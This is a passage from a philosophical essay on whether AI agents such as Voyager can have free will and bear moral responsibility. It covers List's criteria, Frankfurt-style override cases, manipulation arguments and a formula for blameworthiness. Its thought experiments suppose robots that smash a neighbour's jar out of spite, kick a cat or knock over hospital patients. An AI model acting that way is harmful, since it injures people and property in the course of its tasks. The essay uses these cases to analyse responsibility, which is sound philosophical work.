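A thermostat can be described as believing that the room is too cold, wanting it warmer and choosing to turn on the heating. List excludes thermostats by requiring that an explanation in terms of choice be clearly better than one without it. For a thermostat, the mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. As with chess programs, the answer might change if the system were too complex to explain in practice without mentioning goals.

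This makes the verdict depend on how much the explainers know. If engineers learned to predict Voyager's next program from the activity inside GPT-4 as easily as they now predict a thermostat, they would no longer need to mention its goals. It would be strange if Voyager then lost its free will, since nothing about it would have changed. List doesn't define the capacity by the explanation, so he can say that the engineers would have lost a piece of evidence and that Voyager might still have the capacity. But then someone has to say what the capacity is apart from such explanations. The two counterfactuals are the best candidate, because engineers could still test them and get the same results. However, they also seem to be true of the thermostat. Lowering the set point turns the heating off, and with the set point unchanged, the heating would still have come on if the room had been slightly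 colder.

List thinks that companies and other well-organized groups can also pass his test for free will, because economists explain what companies do by saying that they compare options and pick the most profitable. He uses this parallel to support his view of AI. Someone who finds it absurd that a bank has free will could use the same parallel to argue that his test is too easy to pass.

### Do language models have stable beliefs?

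Intentional agency requires beliefs, and a language model may give different users contradictory answers. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to the statistics of their training text. If nothing inside the model stays the same from one prompt to the next, it may have no beliefs that could explain its actions.

In a reply that List quotes, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that although developers train the model only to predict text, an accurate picture of the world helps with that, just as it helps someone who wants to get from Prague to Toronto. Some internal states may therefore have come to work as beliefs, although nobody designed them to. Whether they have is largely an empirical question. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that models represent where places are and when events happened,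 and that these representations persist when the prompt is reworded.

A stable map isn't yet a belief in List's sense, because a belief must also affect what the system does. To show that the map has such an effect, a researcher would have to change Prague's position inside the model and see whether the model then planned a different journey.

Voyager has an advantage here over a language model in a chat window, because its current task, inventory and library of programs are stored outside the language model as text and code, and they stay the same until something changes them. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes agents of this kind as refining their skills through their own experiments and revising their course as they go. List holds that free will belongs to the whole system that chooses, not to the computer it runs on, much as it belongs to a person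 and not to a brain. If we apply this to Voyager, we should look for beliefs in the model, memory and programs working together, so GPT-4's inconsistency in other conversations matters less.

### Changing one's ultimate goals

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari (2026) accept List's conditions for free will as necessary but not sufficient. They think he describes functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without a human's constant help. Voyager, for example, can decide to look for cactus, but it can't decide that discovering things is a waste of time. In their view, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals on the basis of values. An agent can do this, they argue, only if it is conscious and capable of emotions such as guilt and pride, because otherwise nothing would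 matter to it. They hold that moral responsibility requires still more, including sensitivity to norms. They place every current AI system at the level of functional autonomy, and they worry that calling such systems free would let developers blame the machine.

The first of three criticisms is that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power. This doesn't match what he wrote, since his third condition requires that beliefs and desires be real causes. The second comes from the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. Voyager doesn't meet this condition, because an engineer wrote its aim into its instructions. List answers that no human controls everything that shaped their personality either. Kane's reply is that people partly form themselves through difficult choices that nothing determines in advance.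 But anyone who relies on this reply has to give up compatibilism and hope that human brains are indeterministic in the right places.

The third criticism concerns consciousness. List separates consciousness from free will because he can imagine each without the other. A creature that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would still choose among options, and someone hooked up to a machine that fed them experiences would have those experiences without making any choices.

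Revising one's goals may not require feeling. Suppose Voyager had a second instruction, not to damage other players' buildings, and a procedure for comparing its instructions when they conflicted. After several conflicts, it might rewrite its main aim as "discover what you can without taking things apart that others have built". Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari would presumably say that this program doesn't care about buildings, and so isn't acting on values. But that reply makes consciousness the real requirement, and the ability to revise goals adds little to it.

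It is also unclear how anyone revises an ultimate goal. If an agent gives up a goal because it conflicts with a value, the value seems to have been more fundamental than the goal. Plausibly, people have no single ultimate goal and adjust each of their aims in light of the others, which would make the human ability look more like the procedure just described. Martela similarly holds, according to ScienceBlog's summary, that AI agents may have less freedom than people over their overarching purposes, but that this is a difference of degree.

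### Other standards

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), the biologist Keith Farnsworth concluded that no existing robot does. He argued that an agent must be able to predict the results of its options and evaluate them by a goal of its own, which a machine could do in principle. But the agent must also have a self that makes the choice, and for Farnsworth this requires a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts produce and maintain one another, as an animal's organs do. Even quite simple organisms that can learn might qualify without being conscious, but present-day robots don't, because they don't maintain themselves in this way.

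Farnsworth's requirement explains why an animal's goals seem to be its own. A hungry fox looks for food because foxes that don't eat die, whereas Voyager is unharmed if it finds no cactus. But the fox didn't choose to need food. Evolution gave it that goal, much as Wang and colleagues gave Voyager its aim. So a robot that repaired itself and found its own electricity might meet Farnsworth's standard and still fail Kane's.

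Others connect free will with unpredictability, as Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan did in a 2013 paper on creating free will in AI. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, proposes that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. An engineer could give Willy this ability with one extra line of code. After scoring the three actions and settling on the jar, Willy would sometimes discard the result and pick an action at random. It is hard to see why this would make Willy freer, since the second choice doesn't depend on anything Willy values.

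The deterministic agent in *Free Will and Physics* departs from its habits in a more sensible way. It always signs its name with its right hand because that is easier, until its designer adds a goal of showing independence. If someone then challenges it, the agent signs with its left hand, and it can explain that the right hand is much better but that it can choose otherwise. Its behavior is unusual but not random, and anyone who knows about the added goal can predict it.

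The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a more careful version of the demand. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he accepts that a person in a law-governed universe can have free will, but not if it is physically possible to build a machine that predicts all her choices, or gives accurate probabilities for them where certainty is impossible. Nobody knows whether such a machine could exist for humans. One already exists for a language model, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can run a copy and read off the probability of every next word. By Aaronson's standard, then, a language model lacks free will because it can be copied and its choices predicted in this way. Compatibilists like List will ask why an accurate copy should count against the original's free will, since the original has the same reasons for acting whether or not the copy exists.

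Seth Lloyd, a physicist, was interested in whether agents can predict themselves. His 2012 paper *A Turing Test for Free Will* builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. An agent that can reason in a sufficiently general way therefore can't always work out in advance what it will decide, even if it is deterministic. Lloyd's test consists of four questions that an agent asks about itself:

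1. Do I make decisions?
2. Do I use recursive reasoning to make them, that is, reasoning that can take its own results as input?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behavior and that of other decision-makers?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat makes decisions of a sort but fails the second question. Passing the test doesn't mean that an agent has free will, only that it has what Lloyd thinks gives people the impression that they have it. A language model's own answers would prove little, because its training text includes many people's opinions on the subject, so experimenters would have to test each ability separately.

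Manuel and Lenore Blum reach a similar position with their Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model in which many processors compete to broadcast their information to all the others. In their 2022 paper, as List reports, they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. Yet they argue that a deterministic machine of this kind could "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. They call choosing between two or more options the exercise of free will, which any animal or machine with such a brain can do. By that definition, Voyager and Willy also exercise something like free will, if we set aside the brain requirement. The Blums therefore seem to differ from List mainly over whether "free will" should mean the ability to violate physics or the ability to choose between options.

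In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders try to define moral agency without free will. They define an agent as a system that responds to its environment, can change its state without being prompted and can change the rules by which it does so. Because such a system can do good or harm, they count it as a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They reserve free will for beings with special internal states like those of humans. But they also grant that artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are informed and adaptive. The first claim is Moore's conditional, and the second answers Lehrer's objection to it. List thinks this brings their view closer to his own than their terminology suggests. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, starts from Dennett and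 tests language models for responsiveness to reasons and alignment with values. These criteria are closer to Floridi and Sanders's requirements for moral agency than to Lloyd's self-prediction or Farnsworth's self-maintenance.

### When do people say that a robot is free?

List says that his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, so it matters what people without a theory of free will think. He cites a 2024 survey by Aníbal Astobiza in which the public mostly didn't attribute free will to AI systems.

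In experiments published in 2015, Joshua Shepherd described agents that behaved in exactly the same way but differed in whether they were conscious. Most participants said that the conscious agents had free will and that the others did not. Under List's conditions, either both kinds of agent have free will or neither does, because the same explanation in terms of goals and options fits both.

In 2019 Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall used descriptions of humanoid robots to study which aspects of consciousness matter when people judge whether something has free will. According to Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari, they found that guilt, pride and regret connect judgments about consciousness with judgments about free will. People who think a robot is conscious tend to think it can feel such emotions, and people who think it can feel them tend to think it has free will. Philosophers call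 these emotions Strawsonian, after P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that holding people responsible consists largely in reacting to them with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. If Nahmias and colleagues are right, people would consider a robot that saw colors and felt warmth but cared about nothing little freer than one that felt nothing.

These results count against List's claim about common sense, but less clearly against his conditions for free will. The participants judged imaginary robots, and everything they had met that made complex choices was also conscious, so they may have had trouble separating the two. They may also have been thinking about blame, since it seems pointless to reproach a machine that can't feel guilty, and people who wouldn't blame a robot may be reluctant to call it free. A statistical link between the judgments also doesn't show which one people make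 first. Someone who has already decided that a robot is free may then imagine that it could regret what it did.

### An agent that never looks back

The public's standard includes regret, but List's includes nothing like it. List requires an agent to evaluate its options before it acts, though this evaluation can be fast and instinctive. He doesn't require the agent to compare what it did with what it could have done.

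Lloyd's test and the Blums' machine don't require an agent to review its past decisions, which seems right if free will is a capacity to choose. Someone with amnesia so severe that he forgets every decision within a minute can't think "I should have taken the soup", because he no longer knows that he took the salad. But he can still read a menu, remember that he dislikes fish and order something else. It would be very odd to say that he doesn't choose his lunch freely, so he seems to be a counterexample to any account of free will that requires a review of past decisions.

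Voyager does review its attempts, in a limited way. After each one, a second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and, if it failed, lists what is still missing, such as four more planks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Voyager found 73% fewer kinds of item without this check. The check also determines when Voyager stops trying a task and moves on, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the criticism alone. Without the check, Voyager would be much worse at Minecraft, but it would still set itself tasks, have several to choose from and act on the one it picked, so it would meet List's conditions just as well.

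List's method can still allow for self-evaluation in particular cases. Suppose Voyager fails to build a table, and on its second attempt fetches wood first. Its goal and options haven't changed, so they can't explain why it acts differently. The explanation has to include what the check found wrong with the first attempt.

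## Does it make sense to blame a robot for what it did?

A poker program can have several moves available and calculate after a hand how much better the other moves would have done. But nobody would blame it for winning a pensioner's savings, because it doesn't understand that the pensioner needs the money or that this could be a reason to stop. List thinks an agent must have free will to be morally responsible, that is, to be a proper target of praise and blame. He adds that it must also be capable of moral thinking, which other animals arguably are not. Having options and evaluating one's own choices are therefore not sufficient for responsibility, and they may not be necessary either.

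### An override that never acts

Philosophers long assumed that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that this is false. He imagines that Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision, so the threat doesn't excuse him.

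A critic can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a hidden controller, Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against Black's wishes, Black will hypnotize him or manipulate his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

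Suppose a future robot understands property and pain well enough for blame to be worth considering. It is deciding whether to smash a neighbor's jar, and an engineer has secretly installed an override that will take control if the robot is about to leave the jar alone. The robot smashes the jar out of spite, so the override never activates. Without the override, the robot would have reasoned and acted in exactly the same way. It would be strange to excuse the robot because of code that never took control.

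The best-known reply concerns how the override knows when to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains, it needs some earlier sign of what the robot will decide, which creates a dilemma:

- If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that the robot was responsible in the first place.
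- If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, the robot could still have decided otherwise, so it had an alternative after all.

If the robot is deterministic, the override can predict exactly what it will do by running a copy of its program slightly ahead. Incompatibilists will say that the robot wasn't to blame even without the override, because its actions were determined. But then the override isn't what excuses the robot, which is most of what Frankfurt wanted to show.

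Derk Pereboom answers the other half of the dilemma with the case of Joe, who is tempted to cheat on his taxes. Joe can decide to be honest only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and nothing determines whether one will. A device in his brain will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him, but none does, and he cheats without the device's intervention. The device did not need to predict his decision, yet he could not have decided to be honest. An engineer could build a similar robot by letting radioactive decay determine whether it thinks about who owns the jar.

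Other defenders of the traditional principle say that it requires only a general ability to do otherwise, like the ability to play tennis that a player still has when miles from any court. The robot still has the general ability to leave jars alone, so Frankfurt's case doesn't refute this version of the principle. But an agent can have a general ability even if determinism is true, so incompatibilists can't use this version to show that determinism rules out responsibility.

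John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza conclude that an agent's control depends on whether the process that actually led to the act responds to reasons. To test the robot, we could switch off the override and tell the robot that the jar holds the ashes of the neighbor's mother. If this or some other good reason would have stopped it, the robot was sensitive to reasons when it smashed the jar. So even if an agent doesn't need an alternative to be responsible, we still learn whether it is responsible by asking what it would do in other cases.

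### Luther, Cato and the drinker

Luther's "I can do no other" is a different challenge to the traditional principle, because his own conscience stopped him from recanting. Dennett adds that he would be unable to accept money to torture an innocent person, and this inability hardly counts against him. List can answer this case the same way he answers Luther's. Either way, we seem to admire both men more because their values left them so little doubt.

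People said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid answered that this praises Cato's constitution, which was "no more the work of Cato, than his existence". His point is even more plausible for a robot that refuses to hurt anyone because its engineers gave cruelty an enormous penalty, since we would probably praise the engineers.

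Defenders of the principle often reply that Luther helped form his conscience through earlier choices, when he did have alternatives. Similarly, a man who can't control his temper when drunk is to blame for what he does, because he could have stayed sober. A robot's choices may also shape its later character. But if we trace those choices back far enough, we reach values that somebody else gave it before it could choose anything.

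### Robots and manipulated people

Pereboom argues that values of this kind threaten human responsibility too. His argument has four cases, which Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, summarizes. In each one, a man called Plum thinks it over and decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain states to make him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would.
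2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth so that he would often reason selfishly.
3. Plum grew up in a community that encouraged selfish reasoning.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, where earlier causes determine that he will kill White.

Most people feel that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. The fourth case describes everyone if determinism is true. Pereboom sees no morally relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

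Alfred Mele's zygote argument goes straight from design to determinism. *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes the story, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years.
2. From the laws of nature and the state of the universe, she works out which zygote would grow into a man who will bring it about. She assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary.
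3. The zygote becomes Ernie, who thirty years later considers his options and does what Diana planned.
4. Ernie isn't responsible, because Diana designed him to do this.
5. Ernie's zygote doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
6. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

People can at least reply that no goddess or neuroscientist designed them, but a robot does have designers. If its engineers gave it selfish goals before switching it on, it is in the same position as Plum in the second case, whether or not the universe is deterministic. If they can change its goals over the network during a task, its position is closer to Plum's in the first case.

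Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use this similarity to argue that robots can't be responsible. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticize their own values. They borrow another of Mele's examples, about two philosophers. Ann loves working twelve hours a day. Beth prefers a more varied life, until her dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Afterward, the two women would give the same answers if they reflected on how they live, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because what matters is how each of them came by her values.

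For Mele, a value is compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot must have some compelled values. A robot can learn new goals, but it won't do anything, including learn, unless it starts with an objective such as a reward to maximize. They conclude that the robot isn't responsible for actions that stem from this objective. They defend the same view in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

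One objection is that genes and upbringing also give people values they didn't choose. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of outside cause matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say that a value can be compelled even if no agent instilled it. A baby's aversion to pain then seems compelled, since she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to have it, and much of what she later learns depends on it. If starting with such a value rules out responsibility in robots, it seems to rule it out in people too.

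Brainwashing also differs from design because the brainwashers removed Beth's own values, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to override. A reward used in training needn't be one of the finished robot's goals, since the policy can run without the program that calculated the reward. In that respect, training may be more like an upbringing than an instruction the robot can never disobey.

The comparison with upbringing has limits too. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up nearly all of them to become a peace activist. A child starts with many drives that can conflict, and no parent can choose exactly what kind of adult she becomes. But an engineer might give a robot a single goal and block any reasoning that could lead it to question that goal. Such a robot would have much less chance than the soldier's son to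 change its mind, so it would have a better excuse for what it did. Whether an agent was designed therefore seems to matter less than how much its design allows it to reconsider its goals.

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) similarly argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories put much stricter limits on the design than others.

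One of the two main compatibilist answers to Pereboom is the hard-line reply. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defines it as the claim that the manipulated agent meets every condition for responsibility and is therefore responsible. McKenna defends this reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), though he finds the opposite intuition attractive. If he is right, a robot with the same capacities as Plum would be responsible too.

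A soft-line reply looks for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Turyn finds one between the first two cases. Handcuffs stop a paramedic from saving someone without taking away her skill, and he argues that the neuroscientists in the first case similarly interfere with Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons without removing it. Determinism alone doesn't interfere with anyone's abilities in this way. Turyn's account would excuse a robot that someone hacks mid-task, but apparently not one that has had selfish goals from the start.

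Fischer offers a simple reply to the zygote argument. Suppose Ernie's parents had conceived him in the ordinary way, but intending that he would do a particular act thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for it. It may matter a great deal to whether they are responsible, and the same is true of a robot's makers.

### Punished or debugged?

Pereboom argues mainly against the idea that people deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. Philosophers call this basic desert. He accepts that blame can still be useful, for example to protect people or repair a relationship. Manuel Vargas argues that practices of praise and blame are justified because they make people more sensitive to moral reasons.

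In his 1984 letter *Free will and determinism*, John McCarthy remarked in passing that a child might call a robot bad for kicking her cat without having any opinion on whether robots are "more appropriately punished or debugged". He didn't say in the letter which he preferred. About twenty years later, he still didn't know whether all praise and blame of robots is artificial, though he thought praising a robot might get it to do more of the same.

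Suppose the robot that kicked the cat can't feel anything. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is hard to hold such a machine responsible because nothing we do to it could count as punishment. Taking away its battery for a week would inconvenience only its owner. If punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, a desert theorist has no way to punish the robot.

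An engineer could instead "punish" the robot with a negative reward during training. This is a form of debugging, since it adjusts the robot's program so that it kicks less often. But some ways of debugging resemble blame more than others. The engineer might add a rule that stops the leg whenever the camera detects a cat, which would protect cats but not rabbits. Or the owner might say, "You shouldn't have kicked the cat. You hurt her." If the robot understands why this was wrong, it may become gentler with rabbits and toddlers too. On a forward-looking account, the owner's remark is justified if it tends to have this effect.

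The owner's remark can work this way only if the robot can connect it with what it did and figure out what it should have done instead, which is a form of counterfactual self-evaluation. But an agent doesn't need this ability to have been responsible when it acted. If a man with severe amnesia trips a waiter for fun, he is to blame, even though he can't remember it a minute later. His amnesia doesn't make the act innocent, but it limits what blame can achieve, because reproaching him an hour later won't improve him.

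The two kinds of blame also differ when a robot is reprogrammed. Suppose the engineer restores the robot from a backup made an hour before the kick. It is hard to say whether the restored robot deserves blame for something it has no record of and, in a sense, hasn't done. But it is just as likely to kick a cat again, so it needs correcting as much as before. A thousand copies of the robot that have never encountered a cat would need correcting too. On a forward-looking theory, we can correct them all without first deciding how many wrongdoers there are, as a theory of desert would require.

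If engineers can find the fault and repair it safely, debugging will often be better than blame. Owners usually can't do this, and even engineers may not know which part of a trained network to change. Criticism the robot can understand may then be the best tool, as with Pearl's coach. A correction can work without being blame, though. Turning down a thermostat changes what it does next, but the thermostat doesn't recognize any reason for the change.

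### Putting a number on blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula that covers part of what we ask when we blame someone. It starts with how much more likely the agent's act made a bad outcome than some alternative would have:

δ = max(0, P(harm if the agent does a) − P(harm if the agent does a′))

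Here a is what the agent did and a′ is the alternative. The formula then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

c is the expected cost of an act, and N is a number larger than any of the costs, which we choose to reflect how far cost should count as an excuse. The larger N is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest result. The adjustment for cost is there because we don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger at the price of his own life.

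Suppose a hospital robot can go down a corridor fast, with a 30% chance of knocking someone over, or slowly, with a 5% chance. The penalty for going slowly is 20 points higher than for going fast because the deliveries arrive late, and we set N at 100. If the robot goes fast and knocks over a patient, its blameworthiness is (0.30 − 0.05) × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.2. If the difference in penalty had been 80 points, perhaps because the robot was carrying blood to an operation, its blameworthiness would have been 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the robot had gone slowly and knocked over the patient anyway, its blameworthiness would have been zero, because going fast was even more dangerous.

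The formula uses only probabilities from before the act, so it doesn't depend on what would have happened on this occasion. For the robot that pressed button 1 and failed, "I should have pressed the other button" is true in only one of the two models. But the robot's blameworthiness is zero in both, since neither button was more likely to fail. An engineer can therefore estimate this kind of blame from ordinary trials, even when no trial could show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

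The robot needn't be able to do the calculation, because anyone who has the probabilities and costs can do it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't require the probabilities to be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. We should judge the doctor by the probability he would have had if he had read it. A hospital could likewise judge its robot by accident records that the robot never saw.

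The formula therefore doesn't require an agent to evaluate itself, but we also can't use it to decide whether the agent is a suitable target for blame. It would give a robot vacuum cleaner a blameworthiness score for tripping someone on the stairs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that they ignore the problem of determinism and assume that agents always have choices. They also treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

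Their test for whether an agent intended an outcome is roughly whether it would still have acted if the act had made no difference to that outcome. This is easier to check in a robot than in a person. If we edit the hospital robot's model so that speed has no effect on delivery times, it will presumably slow down, which suggests that it went fast to save time. If we edit the model so that speed has no effect on collisions, it will still go fast, so it didn't intend to hit anyone.

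### Does blaming the robot protect its makers?

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns for itself, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it can seem unfair to blame them. If the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, nobody is responsible for the harm. Blaming the machine would fill the gap, but it might also give the makers an excuse. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari have the same worry about calling AI systems free.

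Companies may well try to excuse themselves by blaming their robots, but this is a bad excuse because blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If someone hires a killer, the killer's guilt doesn't reduce the client's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula works the same way. Suppose the hospital robot's manufacturer knew that the robot would go fast and could have fitted a brake that reduced the chance of a collision from 30% to 3%, at a cost of 10 points on the same scale. The manufacturer's blameworthiness is 0.27 × 0.9, or about 0.24, and the robot's own score of 0.2 doesn't lower it.

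Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse than it seems. The manufacturer may have been unable to predict that this robot would hit this patient on Tuesday, but it could have known that fast robots in busy corridors hit people. If it skipped the tests that would have shown this, we should judge it by the probability of harm those tests would have revealed, as we would judge the doctor who didn't read the warning.

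A gap can still appear when many people contribute to a harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a community of ten fishing boats, where the fish will die out if more than two boats overfish. Suppose all ten do. One captain's choice makes a difference only if exactly two of the other nine overfish, and if the chance of that was 5%, his blameworthiness is at most 0.05. Yet the ten captains together could easily have saved the fish, so as a group their blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among the captains. The same problem would arise if one company trained a robot's model, another built its body and a hospital chose its speed, and each could say its own decision made little difference.

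*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes that we treat responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, rather than as a trait of individuals. This is a sensible way to decide who should watch for which danger, and a robot may well be the best choice for some of them. But assigning a robot a role doesn't make it able to apologize sincerely or pay compensation. In later work, Hakli and Mäkelä also argue against the idea that people and robots can together form a single morally responsible agent.

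Some harms will occur that no reasonable test would have revealed. The manufacturer and the hospital may then both deserve little or no blame, as with any other accident. The injured patient may still be entitled to compensation. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does even after taking every precaution, and nobody has to decide whether the animal deserved blame.
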